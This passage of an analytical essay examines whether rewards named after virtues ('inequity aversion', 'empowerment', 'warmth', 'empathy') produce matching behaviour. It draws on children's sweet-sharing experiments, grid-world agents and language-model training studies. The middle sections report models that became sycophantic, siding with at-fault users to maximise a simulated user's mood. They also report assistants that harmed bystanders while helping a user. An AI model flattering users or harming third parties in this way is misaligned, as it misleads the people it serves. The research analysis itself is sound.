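This is also the utility of a person who doesn't care about equality but values each point the other person loses at α/(1 + α) of a point. With α = 0.75, that is about 0.43 points. Both people would refuse any share below 30 per cent, and they would make the same decision in every other choice that leaves them behind or level.

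Inequity-averse and spiteful players behave differently once they can get ahead. Suppose two players have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of the other's. An inequity-averse player would end up poorer and 4 points ahead, so the formula gives them no reason to do it. A spiteful player would do it, because the other's loss is worth 5 × 0.43 ≈ 2.1 points to them, more than the 1 point they give up.

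### Sweets handed out by an adult

Blake and McAuliffe (2011), in *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, devised a game without a stingy proposer. Two children who don't know each other sit face to face, and an adult places sweets on a tray in front of each. One child, the decider, can pull a green handle to deliver the sweets to both children, or a red one to drop them all into a covered bowl so that neither child gets any. Because the adult sets the shares, the other child has done nothing the decider could want to punish.

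The researchers tested 178 pairs of children aged 4 to 8 in parks in and around Boston. In 86 of the pairs, the decider could accept or refuse the sweets offered in each of 12 rounds. Six rounds offered one sweet to each child, and six offered one to the decider and four to the peer. Children rarely refused the equal shares. Twelve of the 22 four-year-olds refused the unequal shares more often than the equal ones, as did 27 of the 28 seven- and eight-year-olds.

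In the other 92 pairs, the decider was offered four sweets and the peer one. Only the eight-year-olds refused this more often than an equal share. Refusing meant giving up four sweets to remove a lead of three, which would require a β above 4/3, more than Fehr and Schmidt allow. Spite is a poor explanation, since the decider lost four sweets by refusing and the peer lost only one. These refusals are the best evidence in the game for a real dislike of inequality, although parents and others were watching, and some children may have wanted to look fair.

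Children might also refuse a poor share to make the adult offer a better one. McAuliffe and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 124 pairs aged 4 to 9. The adult chose the shares in half of the rounds, and a shuffled card decided them in the other half. The children refused equally often in both, so they were probably not bargaining with the adult.

In a second experiment, 201 children played without a peer, and the sweets on the other tray went back into the bag. Deciders still often refused one sweet when the other tray held four, although there was nobody to envy or harm. They may have compared their sweet with the larger reward and found it disappointing. Children of all ages refused more often when a peer would get the four sweets, so disappointment explains only part of their refusals. With a peer present, eight- and nine-year-olds refused a larger share for themselves more often than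 an equal one, but a separate group of the same age who played alone did not.

### When the peer keeps the sweets

Leaving the peer's chair empty removes both the person the decider could compare with and the person they could deprive. *Children reject inequity out of spite* (McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken, 2014) kept the better-off peer and varied only the effect of a refusal. The participants were children aged 4 to 9 and a group of adults.

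In one version, the decider could accept one sweet while the peer got four, or refuse and leave both with nothing. In the other, the peer got four sweets whether the decider accepted or refused the one. A child who refuses out of frustration should do so in both versions, since the offer is equally disappointing. But if the child wants the peer to have less, they should refuse only in the first, because refusing in the second loses them a sweet without taking any from the peer.

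Children refused unequal shares more often when refusing deprived the peer, but adults did not. McAuliffe and colleagues conclude that spite is present early in childhood and suggest it may be unique to humans.

The comparison is good evidence that children refuse partly to take sweets away from the peer. Frustration may also play a part, because a higher refusal rate in one version is compatible with some children refusing in both. The comparison doesn't show whether the children wanted the peer to have less or only wanted not to be behind. With α = 1, accepting the single sweet has a utility of 1 − 3 = −2. Refusing has a utility of 0 if the peer loses the four sweets and −4 if the peer keeps them. An inequity-averse child would therefore refuse when the peer loses the sweets and accept when the peer keeps them, as a spiteful child would.

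| Motive | Peer loses four sweets if decider refuses | Peer keeps four sweets | No peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration at the smaller reward | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Dislike of having less than a peer | refuse | accept | accept |
| Spite | refuse | accept | accept |

McAuliffe told the Yale Daily News that spitefulness is a willingness to make another person worse off even if this brings no benefit or hurts oneself. This definition is about behavior, and a child who gives up a sweet only to close the gap with another child meets it. In this sense, "spite" and "aversion to disadvantageous inequity" can describe the same refusal.

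### Adults, sweets and money

The adults in the 2014 experiment rarely refused unequal shares of sweets. When they did, they more often refused the larger share than the smaller one. Steve Chang, a psychologist at Yale, told the Yale Daily News that the adult results were less trustworthy because adults probably care less about Skittles, and proposed using something like money instead.

*Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality in a task designed for children* (McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken, 2022) reports an experiment with 104 pairs of adults in a public square in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some pairs played for Skittles and others for tokens worth 10 cents each. Adults playing for tokens refused a split of one for themselves and four for their partner more often than they refused equal shares. Those playing for Skittles did not, and 18 of these 62 people didn't want to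 take any Skittles home.

So adults will give up a small reward to avoid having less than a stranger, if they care about the reward. They still refused less often than children had in the earlier experiment, even when they played for money. The researchers suggest that adults may see accepting as an easy way to be nice, since they lose nothing and the partner gets four tokens. But refusing always took away the partner's tokens too, so the study cannot show whether these adults refused out of frustration or because they wanted the partner to have less.

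The impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game, comes closer to an answer. In it, the proposer keeps the larger share even if the responder refuses the smaller one. A responder who turns down 5 yuan out of 50 ends up 5 yuan poorer and 45 behind the proposer instead of 40. No positive α and no amount of spite would make that refusal worthwhile.

Some people still refuse. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* cites this finding by Yamagishi and colleagues and suggests that people refuse in order to show that they do not want to be part of an unfair interaction. However, *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* compared the two games and found that responders refused offers of 15, 10 and 5 yuan out of 50 more often in the ultimatum game. So whether a refusal hurts the proposer does matter to adults bargaining over money. But unlike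 the children's peer, this proposer has made an unfair offer, so the responder may be retaliating.

### Paying to make others more equal

The strongest support for the original name is that people will pay to help others. McAuliffe and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Dawes and colleagues in which players received random amounts of money and could then pay to change what others had. They paid to take money from players who had received more and to give money to those who had received less. Because the amounts were random, nobody had done anything to deserve punishment, and a spiteful person would not have paid to make anyone richer.

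Researchers disagree more about people who have been cheated. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, used a game in which one player could steal from another. According to the review *Punishment*, the victim always lost the same amount, but the theft did not always leave the victim poorer than the thief. If victims wanted to repay the harm, they should have punished in every case, but they punished only when the theft left them poorer than the thief.

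*Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* objects that victims in this experiment could fall behind only through theft. They might have been punishing the theft, but only when it also left them poorer than the thief. When inequality arose without theft, people did not reliably punish it. This fits badly with the 2007 experiment, in which people paid to reduce the money others had received purely by luck.

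Someone who punishes because they dislike inequality should stop when payoffs are equal. In a follow-up to the theft experiment, victims could choose how much to deduct, and the most common choice left both players with equal payoffs. But according to the same critique, when people can inflict any amount of punishment for a fixed price, they most often leave the target poorer than themselves. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a punisher with any β above zero would stop at equality, because further deductions would lower their utility even if they cost no extra money. Victims in the follow-up may therefore have stopped at equality as much to save money as to be fair.

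The review still finds that, across laboratory studies, people's decisions to punish depend at least as much on inequality as on losses. This does not rule out spite, because according to the review, people would be sensitive to inequality whether they wanted to restore equality or to compete with the other player.

### Two kinds of people who refuse

*Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two large experiments that found two distinct groups among people who refused low offers. When given the power to divide money in a dictator game, where the other player has no say, one group shared fairly. The second group did not, and the researchers call them spiteful punishers. They add that other kinds of experiments have found competitive, spiteful people who punish antisocially, which can undermine cooperation.

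*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* reports a similar split among 453 people, 263 of whom refused at least one unfair offer. On a measure of prosocial behaviour with an overall average of zero, those who refused scored 0.04 and those who never refused scored −0.03. Whether someone had refused an unfair offer therefore had almost no relation to how well they treated others.

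A difference did appear in a second game, where participants could pay to punish someone who had treated another person unfairly. The 144 who both refused unfair offers and paid to punish on another's behalf scored 0.35. The remaining 119, who refused unfair offers to themselves but would not pay to punish for anyone else, scored about −0.33, a figure inferred from the averages.

The study calls these 119 people spiteful punishers, which may be too harsh. Someone who minds being worse off than others, but doesn't care how others fare compared with each other, would make the same choices without wanting to hurt anyone. Fehr and Schmidt's "self-centered" player is much like this. Still, "fair-minded" and "averse to inequity" are not natural descriptions of someone who objects to unfairness only when they are its victim.

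### What a refusal says about the name

Averages over such a mixed group can be misleading. If half the players in an experiment pay only to bring down the rich and the other half pay only to raise the poor, the group will look averse to inequality in both directions, although no single player is. To show that a person is averse to inequality in both directions, researchers have to observe that person both when they have less than others and when they have more.

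In three studies with 501 children, *The Development of Inequity Aversion* found that children aged 7 and 8 were more likely than those aged 4 to 6 to choose to leave themselves worse off than someone else. Yet in Blake and McAuliffe's game, older children were also more likely to refuse such inequality when an adult imposed it. A fixed α cannot produce both results because it penalizes being behind equally, however the gap came about. The researchers attribute the results to children learning to distinguish fair from unfair inequality. If they are right, what children dislike is inequity, and the difference between two payoffs does not measure it correctly.

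The formula fits fair-minded and spiteful adults equally well when they refuse a low offer. Estimating α from ultimatum game refusals gives the same number for someone who would have shared the money equally and someone who would have kept it all, as long as both refuse the same offers.

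## Do other rewards with kind names go wrong in the same way?

Other rewards with kind names have gone wrong too, mostly because their formulas leave out somebody's interests. A reward for empowering one person doesn't account for the people nearby, a reward for a group's total doesn't measure how the group divides it, and a reward for a user's mood doesn't measure whether the user has heard the truth. It is less common for a reward to produce the opposite of the behaviour it is named after. One empathy reward produced flattery, but this stopped when researchers changed the mix of users in training.

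### Empowering one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants to increase a simulated user's empowerment while a simulated bystander shared the same space. "Empowerment" sounds generous when someone else gains it, whereas the influence reward gives an agent power over others.

Empowerment is again a form of mutual information, here between a person's actions and the situation a few steps later. Suppose someone on a grid picks one of four directions at random. If all four neighbouring squares are free, each choice leads to a different place, and empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block two of the squares, half of the choices leave the person standing still. The three possible outcomes then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and empowerment is 1.5 bits. Someone who cannot move at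 all has 0 bits. (A single blocked square costs nothing, because standing still is then a fourth distinct outcome.)

Suppose boxes block two of the user's squares and one of the bystander's. If the assistant moves a box from the user's side to the bystander's, the user's empowerment rises from 1.5 to 2 bits and the bystander's falls from 2 to 1.5. The assistant is rewarded for the user's gain and isn't penalized for the bystander's loss. It would earn as much by pushing the box into an empty corner, so the reward is indifferent to the bystander. If the box can only go to the bystander's side, the harmful move earns more than leaving the box alone. That is reversal if "empowerment" is supposed to cover everyone present, but the name is accurate if it refers only to the user.

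Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5-by-5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. For comparison, they trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
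|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27 to 96 per cent, but the empowerment reward produced only those between 27 and 56 per cent. The 96 per cent rate comes from goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured the user's goal. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it had less reason to freeze anyone.

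The paper's definition counts any loss of empowerment, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander purely by chance would therefore do worse than the random assistant in about half of the layouts. Rates near 50 per cent show that helping one person often reduces another's empowerment, but they don't show that trained assistants harm bystanders more than random ones do. The empowerment-seeking assistant's rates were 27 and 31 per cent, so it usually left the bystander at least as well off as the random assistant did.

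The layouts also affect the rates. The program that generated them placed boxes around the user and kept the others off the bystander's shortest route, so the bystander had more to lose than to gain when the assistant moved boxes.

Some of the harm was easy to see in recordings. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there, so clearing the corner would not have helped the user.

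Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested this joint reward in 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before reaching their goal. The original reward had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders earned more from reaching their goals, but users earned less.

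The joint reward also does not specify who should have the empowerment. In the box example, moving the box shifts half a bit from the bystander to the user, so the sum stays at 3.5 bits.

### A prosocial reward that left some agents with nothing

A reward for a group's total has the same gap. In the supplement to their influence experiments, Jaques and colleagues trained "prosocial" agents with the formula

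reward = own points + η × sum of the other agents' points

They tried values of η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both Cleanup and Harvest. As they expected, the groups earned more in total. But in every Cleanup solution they found with a total above 20 points, at least one agent earned zero or less. Twenty points is a low total, since agents with no added reward term finished at 89.

The formula makes this outcome less surprising. Suppose five agents share 100 apples equally. With η = 0.85, each gets a reward of 20 + 0.85 × 80 = 88. If one agent instead does all the cleaning and the other four eat 25 apples each, the cleaner gets 0.85 × 100 = 85, so giving up all 20 of its apples lowers its reward by only 3. If this division of labour increases the harvest to 104 apples, the cleaner gets 88.4, more than it got from an equal share.

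An agent that does nothing useful also has little reason to start eating. Taking an apple that another agent would have eaten adds 1 point to its own score but removes 0.85 from the other part of its reward, so it gains only 0.15. The agents with nothing may therefore have spent their time cleaning, or they may never have learned to do anything useful. Jaques and colleagues do not report which.

If they were cleaners, "prosocial" describes them well, because they worked for others and got no apples in return. The name is misleading only if it also suggests fairness. An agent's reward doesn't depend on how the others divide apples among themselves, so moving an apple from a rich agent to a poor one doesn't change any third agent's reward. For much the same reason, the poorest agent in Cleanup got nothing under the reward term that Mohamed and colleagues named "empathetic influence".

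### Language models trained to sound warm

With language models, kindness usually means the tone and content of an answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the effects of training models for a warmer tone. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than a reward term.

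The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's answers in 1,617 conversations with people so that they sounded like a close, supportive friend, without changing the facts. They then trained five models of different sizes on the rewritten answers and compared each model with its original version.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the version published in Nature, reports that the warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, compared with original error rates between 4 and 35 per cent.

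The gap widened when users were wrong or unhappy. In some tests, the researchers added a false belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, but it narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

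Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was responsible:

- **General ability.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
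- **A cold tone.** Three models trained on the same conversations with blunt, neutral answers ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.
- **Instructions alone.** Telling a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that another comparison was missing: one with a model trained on the same conversations with the answers unchanged. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table gives the scores for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B.

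| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| Common misconceptions | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 34% | 42% |
| Trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |

In three of the four tests, training on the original answers did at least as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the mismatch between long chats and short test questions, but they accept that tone also matters.

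This is a good reason to doubt that warmth explains all the errors in small models. It is less convincing for the larger models, which mostly kept their accuracy after training on cold answers. It also provides little evidence about false beliefs, because the models in the newer study already gave the flattering answer more than 90 per cent of the time on its sycophancy test before training, so they had little room to get worse.

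Whether "warmth" is a misleading name depends on what people expect from a warm adviser. The name fits the definition Ibrahim and colleagues use, which is how far a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, and human raters agreed that the trained models sounded warmer. But someone who expects a warm adviser to look after their interests would be disappointed by a model that agrees with their mistakes. Training rewarded imitation of the rewritten answers and never compared a kind falsehood with an unwelcome truth, so this is not a case of indifference or reversal in a reward term.

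### Rewarding the user's mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained language models on an explicit reward for empathy. A second language model plays a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

The trained model's score on a benchmark for emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift to "genuinely empathic styles", but the benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training. Their other tests covered small talk, mathematics, programming and following instructions, so none measured honesty or whether the advice served the user's interests. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can You Break RLVER?* that such evaluations assume cooperative, honest users, while real users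 may press a model for unconditional validation.

Shi and colleagues did measure honesty after training a model on a different empathy reward. A judge model rated how well each reply understood the user, how warmly it was written and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The reward also included a smaller term for qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against. The model's counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while honesty under pressure fell from 26 to 20 per cent and trivia accuracy from 35 to 29 per cent. Its score on common misconceptions stayed at 77 per cent.

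This is weak evidence that the training made the model less honest. Shi and colleagues trained the model only once, and the honesty test has 125 questions, so the decline amounts to seven or eight answers.

### Users who want to hear that they are right

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined the emotion reward more closely. In the original pool of simulated users, 24.6 per cent privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. This wish is hidden from the model, and the user's first message gives only a weak hint of it.

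A made-up example shows why a minority of such users can matter. Suppose everyone asking for advice has behaved badly. Users who want validation finish with a score of 90 if the model takes their side and 30 if it names their fault. The others finish at 60 if it takes their side and 70 if it is candid. If a quarter of users want validation and the model treats everyone alike, the average scores are

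- taking the user's side: 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 60 = 67.5
- being candid: 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 60

The model gets more reward by siding with every user, although three quarters of them would have preferred candour. With these numbers, siding with every user gets more reward than candour whenever more than one user in seven wants validation.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same model with 0, 12, 24.6 and 50 per cent validation-seekers. They then gave the models 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had been in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged half of the writers to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34 per cent of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault.

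For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the models sided with writers who were at fault 3 or 4 points more often. They also sided more often with writers who were not at fault, and they still distinguished between the two groups as well as before.

Asking for honesty did not measurably protect writers. In groups trained with the original mix or with 50 per cent validation-seekers, the rate rose by an average of 11 points when at-fault writers asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they did not ask.

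In another version, the model could see each user's goal during training. It sided with users who wanted validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of other users who were at fault. The emotion reward therefore produces the opposite of empathy for a user who is at fault and wants validation, if empathy includes concern for that user's interests. The same reward can favour an honest answer for users who want candour, but a model that cannot tell users apart may not learn to give one.

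The problem also appears in models that other developers have released. Five of the six usable models trained with empathy rewards sided more often than the models they were built from with writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. In one, Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30 to 64 per cent. These comparisons are less conclusive than the controlled experiment, because the released models also differed in their data and training methods.

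### An empathy reward without the flattery

When Zhang and colleagues removed the validation-seekers from training but kept the same reward formula, the emotion reward no longer made the main model more flattering. In three runs, the model sided with 34 to 36 per cent of at-fault writers, compared with 34 per cent before training.

Of these cases, this is the best evidence that a reward with a kind name can avoid producing the opposite behaviour. But it depends on what the users want, and developers cannot choose that for real users. In a single run with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the measured behaviour still rose by 6 points without any validation-seekers.

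The result also shows only that the model did not become more flattering. Its scores on a separate test of emotional intelligence did not vary systematically with the share of validation-seekers, and they differed too much between runs to show whether any mix had made the model more empathetic.

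## Does the as-if defense survive when the name predicts the wrong behaviour?

Researchers who name a reward after a virtue can reply to critics that they only mean the agent behaves as if it had that virtue. They might intend the name as a prediction of the agent's behaviour, an interpretation of it, a claim that the reward does the job the trait does in people, or a technical label. "Inequity aversion" is wrong as a prediction or an interpretation wherever the reward favours the opposite behaviour. It may be defensible as a claim that the reward does the same job as the human trait, but only because people can be spiteful too. As a technical label it cannot be wrong, but then nobody can infer from it that the agent is fair. "Social influence" is a better name on all four readings, provided nobody takes it to mean helpful influence.

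### Leaves, billiards and a rival name

The best-known defense of as-if reasoning comes from economics. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, suggests that leaves grow as if each deliberately sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbours are. Leaves do not seek anything, yet the hypothesis correctly predicts that they are usually denser on the south side of a tree, and less so if something shades that side. Expert billiard players likewise make their shots as if they knew the formulas for the paths of the balls.

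Friedman concludes that the test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions come true, however unrealistic its assumptions. A defender can use this to answer the complaint that a grid-world agent has no feelings about fairness. But the defender must then also accept Friedman's grounds for rejecting a hypothesis, which are that its predictions often fail, or fail more often than those of an alternative.

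The obvious alternative to "inequity aversion" is "envy". Suppose two agents can give each other points or fire the fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. One of them has the weights that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, 5 for being behind and 0.05 for being ahead. The table shows how each act would change that agent's reward and what each name would lead us to expect.

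| Possible act | Change in reward | If "averse to inequity" | If "envious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine a partner who is 50 points ahead | +244 | does it | does it |
| Fine a partner who is 5 points ahead | +21.8 | refrains | does it |
| Give 1 point to a partner who is 10 points behind | −0.9 | does it | refrains |
| Fine a partner who is 10 points behind | −3.45 | refrains | refrains |

In the second row, the fine would turn a small gap into a much larger one. An agent that follows its reward would do what "envious" suggests in all four cases, but what "averse to inequity" suggests in only two.

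These cases are not a random sample, so the score doesn't show how often either name would mislead people in a real game. The score also depends on the weights. With no penalty for being behind and a weight of 0.6 for being ahead, the agent would gain 0.2 by giving away a point and lose by firing at anyone. "Averse to inequity" would then be right three times and "envious" once. The same name covers both agents, so it can't reliably predict what each will do.

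Taken literally, the name "social influence" predicts only that the agent will change what others do, and the formula rewards exactly that. If we take the name to mean that the agent will help others, it fits the results in Cleanup and Harvest, where groups with the reward collected more apples. But that reading would wrongly lead us to expect help from the habitual helper in the passage, which gets more reward for blocking its neighbour.

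### Are the games odd?

A defender can reply that the names fail only in odd games. Friedman's discussion of falling bodies supports this kind of reply. The distance an object falls in a vacuum is

s = ½ × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as if it were in a vacuum. A feather does not, and neither does a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, but nobody gives up the formula because of feathers. Friedman treats the circumstances in which a formula works as part of the hypothesis, and expects scientists to revise them as they learn more.

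So a defender may say that agents with this reward behave as if averse to inequity under certain conditions. Three conditions would cover most of the cases discussed so far:

- The agents start out equal.
- Whoever is ahead got there by taking too much.
- A punisher can take away just enough to close the gap.

Fehr and Schmidt's game with the common fund meets all three conditions. The take-apples game and the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier conviction do not, because their players start unequal. Even Harvest fails the third condition, because its beam always takes 50 points.

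That is awkward, because the penalty for being behind gets its best results in Harvest. Readers can correctly predict from a reward's name how well a group will do, but still be wrong about the behaviour that produces that result.

The excluded games are not especially odd, either. Outside a laboratory, people seldom start out equal, and those who are ahead may have worked harder or simply been lucky. A claim about fairness that excludes unequal starts therefore leaves out much of what people argue about, whereas a law of falling bodies that excludes feathers still covers most of what people drop.

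It also matters when the defender decides where the theory applies. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, complain that economists often add a parameter with a psychological name to a formula, find that the formula now fits their data better, and count this as support for the psychology. But an extra parameter can hardly make the fit worse. Berg and Gigerenzer quote the economists Binmore and Shaked, who demand that researchers state where a theory applies before testing it on data they did not use to build it. Fehr and Schmidt (2010), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied to Binmore and Shaked's criticism of their model.

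The same worry applies to trained agents. Hughes and colleagues found their best weights by trying a range of values. This is normal practice in machine learning and a reasonable way to find a reward that works. But it weakens the claim that the name predicted cooperation, because the weights were chosen after seeing which ones worked.

A later experiment, in which Mohamed and colleagues trained seven agents in Harvest, comes closer to a fresh test. The inequity-averse groups almost stopped eating. But the researchers had chosen the weights in trial runs, so the result is not evidence about the original weights.

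### What the formula predicts

A misleading name may not matter as long as the formula predicts what agents do. This defense has considerable merit, because the changes in reward in the table above come from the formula alone, and anyone who knew the weights could have foreseen that an agent averse to being behind might destroy a richer player's apples.

By Friedman's own standards, the formula is better than the name. He compares the hypothesis that leaves seek sunlight with the hypothesis that they grow better where there is more sun. Both predict where the leaves will be, but he prefers the second because it belongs to a theory that covers more phenomena and has passed more tests that could have refuted it. The inequity formula similarly covers the cases where the name predicts behaviour correctly and those where it doesn't.

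So the reply is a good defense of the formula, but accepting it means giving up the name. It also makes "as if" mostly unnecessary. Billiard players do not use the physicist's equations, so we can only say that they play as if they did. With a trained agent, the formula is in the program that calculates the reward and adjusts the network, so we can say without "as if" that the program trained the agent to maximise this sum. We need the phrase only to get from that claim to "the agent is fair", which is the step in doubt.

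The reward formula doesn't perfectly predict behaviour either. Agents that haven't finished learning, like some of Tennant and colleagues' equality agents, may act against their own reward.

### Traits as patterns in behaviour

Few readers will work through an agent's reward formula, and even those who do can't calculate by hand how five learning agents will behave over a thousand steps. Readers need a shorter description, and a word like "envious" or "kind" might serve. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a philosophical account of when such words are justified.

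People predict one another by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), anything is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally, and some computers clearly qualify. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's view that the existence of a belief "can be confirmed only by an assessment of the success of that strategy". If this is right, an agent could be kind in the same modest sense in which a chess program wants to win, without anyone having to find kindness in its network.

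Dennett explains the idea with pictures of 900 dots, printed in runs of ten black and ten white with some random errors. Describing such a picture as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is shorter than listing every dot, as long as there aren't too many exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. Words for traits save effort in much the same way. If I know a colleague is stingy, I can guess that they won't offer to pay the bill, and the word is still useful even if they once bought everybody lunch.

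So on the interpretive version, a few spiteful acts would not refute the claim that an agent is averse to inequity, as long as its overall behaviour still fits that description.

But Dennett also describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on how a sequence will continue. Jones relies on a simple pattern and treats its errors as noise. Brown has found a further pattern in those errors, so Brown makes fewer mistakes but does more work. Jones can reply that the simple pattern is real too, since betting on it makes money, perhaps as much as Brown makes.

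Suppose Jones bets on the behaviour of an agent with the weights 5 and 0.05 by assuming it is averse to inequity, while Brown uses the formula. Jones's mistakes will be systematic. Jones will lose when the agent is slightly behind and can do a lot of damage while giving up little, or when it is ahead and could share. Brown can predict when this will happen. Jones can't argue that simplicity is worth a few errors, because "envious" is just as easy to use as "averse to inequity" and would have won the bet in all four cases in the table.

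Dennett adds that the choice of pattern may depend on how dangerous the errors are. A name that is right most of the time may therefore still be a bad basis for trust. For example, an agent might be deciding whether to harvest next to another whose designers call it inequity-averse. The first agent gains 1 point each time the other leaves it alone and loses 50 each time the other fires. If the other leaves it alone nine times out of ten, as the name suggests, it gains 9 points and loses 50 over ten attempts, a net loss of 41. To break even, it would have to be left alone 50 times out of 51.

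Jones might say that the agent trained with the influence reward in Box Trapped is kind, and Brown that it likes to affect others. Both would have correctly predicted that it would open the box, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer "kind".

Dennett allows that two interpretations could be equally reliable in the long run, disagree in particular cases, and both be legitimate, with no deeper fact to decide between them. "Kind" and "fond of influence" could be such a pair only if they predicted about equally well overall, and the formula gives us reason to doubt that they do. "Kind" should predict worse whenever hindering the neighbour would be the less expected act, because hindering then earns more reward.

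An interpretation can also fail outright. In Dennett's example, someone denies that a woman believed her gun was loaded, claiming she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Each new fact requires a stranger story. Suppose an agent in Take apples destroys everything a richer player has and ends up with ten apples while the other has none. A defender could say the agent objected to the other player's head start. The defender would then need another story to explain why it didn't stop when they were level, and another to explain why it saw nothing unfair in the result.

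Dennett contrasts everyday psychology with astrology, which has made people rich "only by selling the patterns to others", never by betting on them. The name "inequity aversion" is a much better guide than astrology. From it, we can correctly predict that an agent will respond to differences in payoff and that someone far ahead risks a fine, but we would wrongly predict how the agent will treat small leads and poorer partners.

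### The same role as in people

A defender might care more about the reward's function than about prediction. On this view, an agent has something like inequity aversion if its reward has the same causes and effects in the agent as inequity aversion has in people.

This is close to what Hughes and colleagues claimed in 2018. They describe people with inequity-averse preferences as both prosocial and willing to punish defectors, and they assign one of these roles to each of their two penalties.

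On this version, a spiteful act may count in favour of the name. McAuliffe and colleagues found that children refused sweets more often if refusing also took sweets away from a luckier child. Some adults who turn down low offers keep the money for themselves when they divide it. If human inequity aversion produces such behaviour, an agent that destroys a richer player's apples is a faithful model of it.

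If the defender says the agent's spite shows that it is like us, then its reward is no longer named after a virtue, and the name gives nobody a reason to expect fair treatment from it. We would likewise expect a faithful model of jealousy to act jealously. The defender could instead say that inequity aversion is a virtue and that spiteful people lack it, but then the spiteful agents lack it too.

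The model's accuracy is also doubtful, since people's refusals seem to depend on things the formula leaves out, such as how the inequality came about.

The later study of reputation by Hughes and colleagues suggests that people and these agents also respond differently to anonymity. They had people play Cleanup in groups of five, and the groups cleaned much less when players could not tell one another apart. The researchers believe that agents with the inequity aversion or social influence rewards would not respond this way, because those rewards don't depend on recognising individuals, but they did not train such agents to check. If they are right, something besides inequity aversion keeps human groups cleaning, and a model that cooperates just as well when players are anonymous leaves it out.

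Berg and Gigerenzer go further and question whether the human trait being modelled exists. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, people consider every option, add up their own payoff and the weighted gaps between it and other people's payoffs, and pick the option with the highest total. (Berg and Gigerenzer describe being ahead as a benefit, although the formula penalises it.) They doubt that anybody could defend this as realistic psychology and call it an as-if model rather than a model of how people decide.

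They also find the explanation nearly circular. Researchers infer that the weights on the gaps are positive because people reject low offers, then say that people reject them because of their social preferences. If that is all we know about the human trait, saying that a reward plays the same role explains little.

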